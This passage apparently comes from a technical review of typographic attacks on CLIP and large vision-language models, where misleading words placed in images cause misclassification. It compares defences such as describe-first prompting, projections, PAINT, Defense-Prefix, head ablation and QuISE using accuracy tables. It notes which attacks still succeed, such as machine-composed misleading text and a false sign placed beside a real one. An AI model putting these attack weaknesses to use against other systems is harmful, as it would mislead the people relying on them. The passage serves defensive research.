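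The extra phrases that Cheng and colleagues gave CLIP test this objection well because they remove the ambiguity. The written word fits "a cat with 'dog' written on it" and "a dog with 'dog' written on it" equally well, so the choice between them depends mostly on the animal. The large gains from these phrases suggest that many of a contrastive encoder's apparent errors come from ambiguous options. The method has a drawback as a defence, since someone has to read the word before writing the phrases.

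The objection is much weaker for LVLMs. SCAM's prompt asks which entity the image depicts, and a photograph of a clock beside a sticky note with "taxi" written on it doesn't depict a taxi. Several LVLMs still chose the written word for about two in five photographs.

### Asking for a description first

Clearer instructions might help large vision-language models, but the evidence seems to conflict. Westerhoff and colleagues found that warning models not to be fooled made almost no difference, but Cheng and colleagues used prompts alone to reduce the accuracy drop caused by misleading text in images by more than half.

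They tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.5 on 1,570 pictures with misleading words printed on them. The questions covered objects, colours, counting and common-sense reasoning. The table shows accuracy on these pictures in percent and the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with and without a prompt asking the model to be "unaffected by typographic texts".

| Instruction | Attacked accuracy | Drop | Attacked accuracy, with request | Drop, with request |
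|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 45.2 | 42.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Focus on what is visible, then answer at once | 57.0 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Describe the image before answering | 69.3 | 24.1 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| Describe it in detail, then add what was missed | 74.0 | 18.2 | 78.1 | 13.9 |

The two studies agree once we account for the answer format. SCAM's prompt allows only "(a)" or "(b)". When LLaVA had to answer at once, asking it to ignore text did not change its accuracy on attacked pictures. The drop in accuracy from clean to attacked pictures shrank by 1.5 points only because the model did slightly worse on clean ones. When LLaVA described the picture first, the same request added 4 to 8 points.

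A description probably helps because the words an LVLM writes become part of its input. If the model writes "a round clock with a yellow note beside it", it can use the word "clock" as well as the image patches when it gives its final answer. Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on where the model's attention goes.

A more detailed prompt can help as much as a bigger model. With the most detailed prompt, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 reached 81.2% on the attacked pictures, about the same as the 34-billion-parameter version when it answered immediately (80.7%). The smaller model must therefore have had much of the information it needed but failed to use it when it answered immediately.

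Writing more before answering doesn't always help, though. Models that reasoned about videos before answering still followed many false captions. Lu and colleagues also used a prompt from Qraitem and colleagues to have models look for suspicious text and logos before answering. On SCAM's photographs, the prompt raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 78.7% to 89.4% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 92.9% to 86.9%. Asking a model to describe the object may work better than asking it to inspect the text, but nobody has compared the two prompts on the same models.

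### Separating spelling from appearance

One remedy for contrastive encoders is to discard the part of the image's vector that represents spelling. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* does this with a projection matrix *W* that shortens the vector. The researchers left the encoder, an OpenAI ViT-B/32 with 512-dimensional vectors, unchanged.

They trained *W* on ImageNet photographs, the same photographs with a string of letters added, and pictures of the strings alone. Half the strings were English words and half were nonsense. To make a projection that ignores spelling, training pulled each marked photograph towards its unmarked version and its object label, and away from the string. Reversing these aims gave a projection that keeps the spelling. A penalty on the size of

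$$I - WW^{\mathsf{T}}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, kept the directions that *W* preserves perpendicular and equally scaled. Without this penalty, the appearance projection's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 13%.

The table shows accuracy in percent. In the reading tests, the encoder had to match a picture of a string to the correct one among about 20,000 typed strings.

| Test | Original, 512 dimensions | Appearance projection, 256 dimensions | Spelling projection, 64 dimensions |
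|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in ImageNet photographs | 56.7 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| The same, with a string added | 33.0 | 40.6 | 0.1 |
| Pictures of English words | 76.3 | 1.4 | 91.9 |
| Pictures of nonsense strings | 61.9 | 0.1 | 88.2 |

Sixty-four dimensions are enough for reading but contain almost nothing that helps name objects. The result holds fairly well outside the training data. On words cropped from real photographs, with 1,000 candidates, the 64-dimensional projection scored 64.6%, compared with 69.4% for the full vector. The appearance projection raised accuracy on the researchers' own photographed attacks from 49.4% to 77.2%.

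The separation isn't complete. The appearance projection lost 6 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, although some of this loss may come from halving the number of dimensions. In another test, CLIP's image encoder alone matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to a picture of the correct written class name, about a hundred times the rate expected from guessing. CLIP's representations of a photographed thing and its written name therefore overlap, even though most of what it uses for reading is separate.

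The projection removes spelling only from the shorter vector it produces. A system can keep the original vector and apply whichever projection suits the task, but someone has to choose which one to apply.

### Changing the encoder's weights

PAINT, the method that Ilharco and colleagues developed, changes the image encoder itself. They first fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of scenes with wrong labels printed on them. Fine-tuning often damages other abilities, so they then mixed the new weights with the old ones:

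$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Here θ stands for all of the encoder's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Ilharco and colleagues chose the α that gave the best average accuracy across the new task and an ordinary task such as ImageNet. Stopping the fine-tuning early gives a similar trade-off, but mixing the weights lets a developer try many values of α without retraining.

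For ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the photographed attacks by 41 points, although the encoder had trained only on printed words and different classes. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 point, so the encoder recognized objects almost as well as before, but ImageNet doesn't test whether it can still read.

Mixing weights doesn't have to damage reading. Ilharco and colleagues also used it to improve digit recognition, and they patched a single ViT-L/14 for nine tasks at once that performed almost as well as nine separate models. Two of those tasks involved digits, but none involved typographic attacks. Patching one encoder for both attacks and word recognition would show whether it can learn to resist misleading words and still read as well.

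### Changing the phrase

Azuma and Matsui left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learned a single new "word" to put before the class name. The phrase "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog", where DP stands for Defense-Prefix. The prefix has no spelling or dictionary meaning, only a vector that training adjusts to minimise

$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(y \mid \bar{x}) + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

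Here *x* is a clean picture, *x̄* is the same picture with a wrong label, and *y* is the right class. The first term is small when the phrases with the prefix give the right class a high probability despite the label. The second measures how much the prefix changes the probabilities for the clean picture, so it penalizes a prefix that alters what the class names mean. Azuma and Matsui set λ to 3.

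"A photo of a dog" can describe a picture of the animal or of the word "dog". The prefix is trained to resolve this ambiguity, presumably by making the phrase's vector less similar to those of pictures of the word. It doesn't change the picture's vector, so the encoder reads as well as before whenever the user leaves the prefix out. The same prefix also worked in a CLIP-based object detector without further training of the detector.

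Azuma and Matsui compared the three methods on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ten clean datasets | The same with printed attacks | Photographed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Appearance projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The projection loses 12 points on clean pictures, which is a lot for a defence. PAINT does best on printed words but worst on photographs, perhaps because Azuma and Matsui trained it on printed words and it partly learned to ignore that particular printed style. The prefix does best on photographs and loses the least on clean pictures.

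Hufe and colleagues later compared the prefix with their own method, which switches off attention heads, on OpenCLIP's larger ViT-L.

| Test | No defence (%) | Defense-Prefix (%) | Heads switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| Materzyńska set | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| PAINT photographs | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
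| Aircraft, clean | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

Switching off heads works better than the prefix on two of the three attack sets, but the prefix works much better on the third. Across all the attacked photographs, accuracy is about 55% without a defence, 66% with the prefix and 70% with the heads switched off. But switching off heads also makes models much worse at reading. In a word-recognition test, ViT-L's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%.

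Reducing the influence of written words mostly didn't lower CLIP's accuracy on clean images noticeably. This suggests that, although text can be legitimate evidence, it didn't often help CLIP to name the objects in these datasets. Aircraft may be an exception, since names and numbers on the fuselage might help to identify the type of aircraft, but switching off heads in four other encoders changed accuracy on aircraft by at most 0.4 points. Standard datasets probably contain little useful text, however, and accuracy could fall more on pictures of packaged food or shop fronts.

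### Checking whether the text matters

Phrases and projections are hard to apply to LVLMs, many of which are available only through a company's interface. QuISE, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, requires only sending pictures and questions to the model. It builds on their finding that text irrelevant to the question has little effect on the answer.

In QuISE, the model first answers the question as usual. It then lists the text in the picture, and a separate text-recognition program locates each piece. The model selects the pieces that might affect its answer. QuISE makes two edited copies of the picture, replacing the selected text with different words unrelated to the question or the scene. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original one.

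Suppose a picture shows a clock beside a note reading "taxi". QuISE uses two copies of the picture, each with a different unrelated word on the note. If the question is what stands beside the note, the model should answer "clock" for both copies, so QuISE replaces the original answer with "clock". If the question is what the note says, the answers for the two copies should differ, so QuISE keeps the original answer, "taxi". QuISE therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the picture contains an attack.

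Lu and colleagues tested this on 8,558 attacked pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes the prompt that asks the model to inspect suspicious text.

| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, undisclosed | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 |

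QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and spoiled about 1% of the answers that were already right. More than half of the pictures come from a set in which an LVLM composed misleading text for each one, and these remained difficult. InternVL3.5's accuracy on them rose from 4.5% to only 39.2%. On SCAM's handwritten notes, every model scored above 95% with QuISE.

Comparing the two answers also preserves much of the model's ability to read. On 1,000 questions about ordinary text in pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original score with QuISE. With one edited copy and no comparison, it kept only 40.5%, although this corrected slightly more of the attack errors. With three copies and a requirement that all three answers agree, it kept 83.2% but corrected fewer errors.

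A drop of one fifth in the reading score is still substantial. It probably happens when the model gives the same wrong answer for both copies, for example because the rest of the scene suggests what a sign would say. QuISE also offers little protection when the question is about text and an attacker has added a false sign beside the real one. If QuISE replaces both signs, the copies no longer contain the right answer, and if the model's answers for the two copies differ, QuISE falls back on the original answer, which may be wrong.

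Fine-tuning can instead teach a model when to trust text. The mixed training that Waseda and colleagues gave LVLMs encouraged this because it included questions about text, which a model that ignored all writing would have failed. But some of the improvement probably came from a shortcut, so it doesn't show that the models fully learned this.

### Do larger models separate the two more easily?

Ilharco and colleagues, who found larger CLIP encoders easier to repair, also measured how well a patched model avoids trading one task against another. They compared the best mixture of weights for both tasks with the best mixture for each task separately. If *S* is accuracy on the ordinary task and *T* is accuracy on the new one, the shortfall is

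$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\alpha} S(\alpha) + \max_{\alpha} T(\alpha)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\alpha}\left[S(\alpha) + T(\alpha)\right]$$

For example, suppose the best scores are 76% on ImageNet and 90% on the new task, but the best single mixture gets 75% and 88%. The average drops from 83% to 81.5%, a shortfall of 1.5 points. On Ilharco and colleagues' classification tasks, this shortfall shrank as the encoders grew. Fine-tuning also changed the direction of the larger encoders' weights less, so they seem to need smaller adjustments to learn something new.

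That would make many kinds of repair easier, so it isn't specific evidence about reading. Hufe and colleagues provide more direct evidence by reporting reading scores after switching off heads. ViT-B lost 55% of its original word-recognition score and ViT-L lost 46%, while the three larger encoders lost between 19% and 27%. Gains on RTA-100 were similar at every size, between 12 and 17 points. Larger encoders therefore kept more of their reading ability for a similar gain in robustness. This may be because reading and naming objects overlap less in them, or because the search missed more of the heads involved in reading.

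The learned prefix shows no such trend. Averaged over the three sets of photographed attacks, it added about 18 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 17 for OpenCLIP's ViT-L. The larger encoder was about as easy to correct, but two results can't establish a trend, and the encoders differ in training data as well as size. The evidence for LVLMs is thinner still because Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on only one model size from each family.
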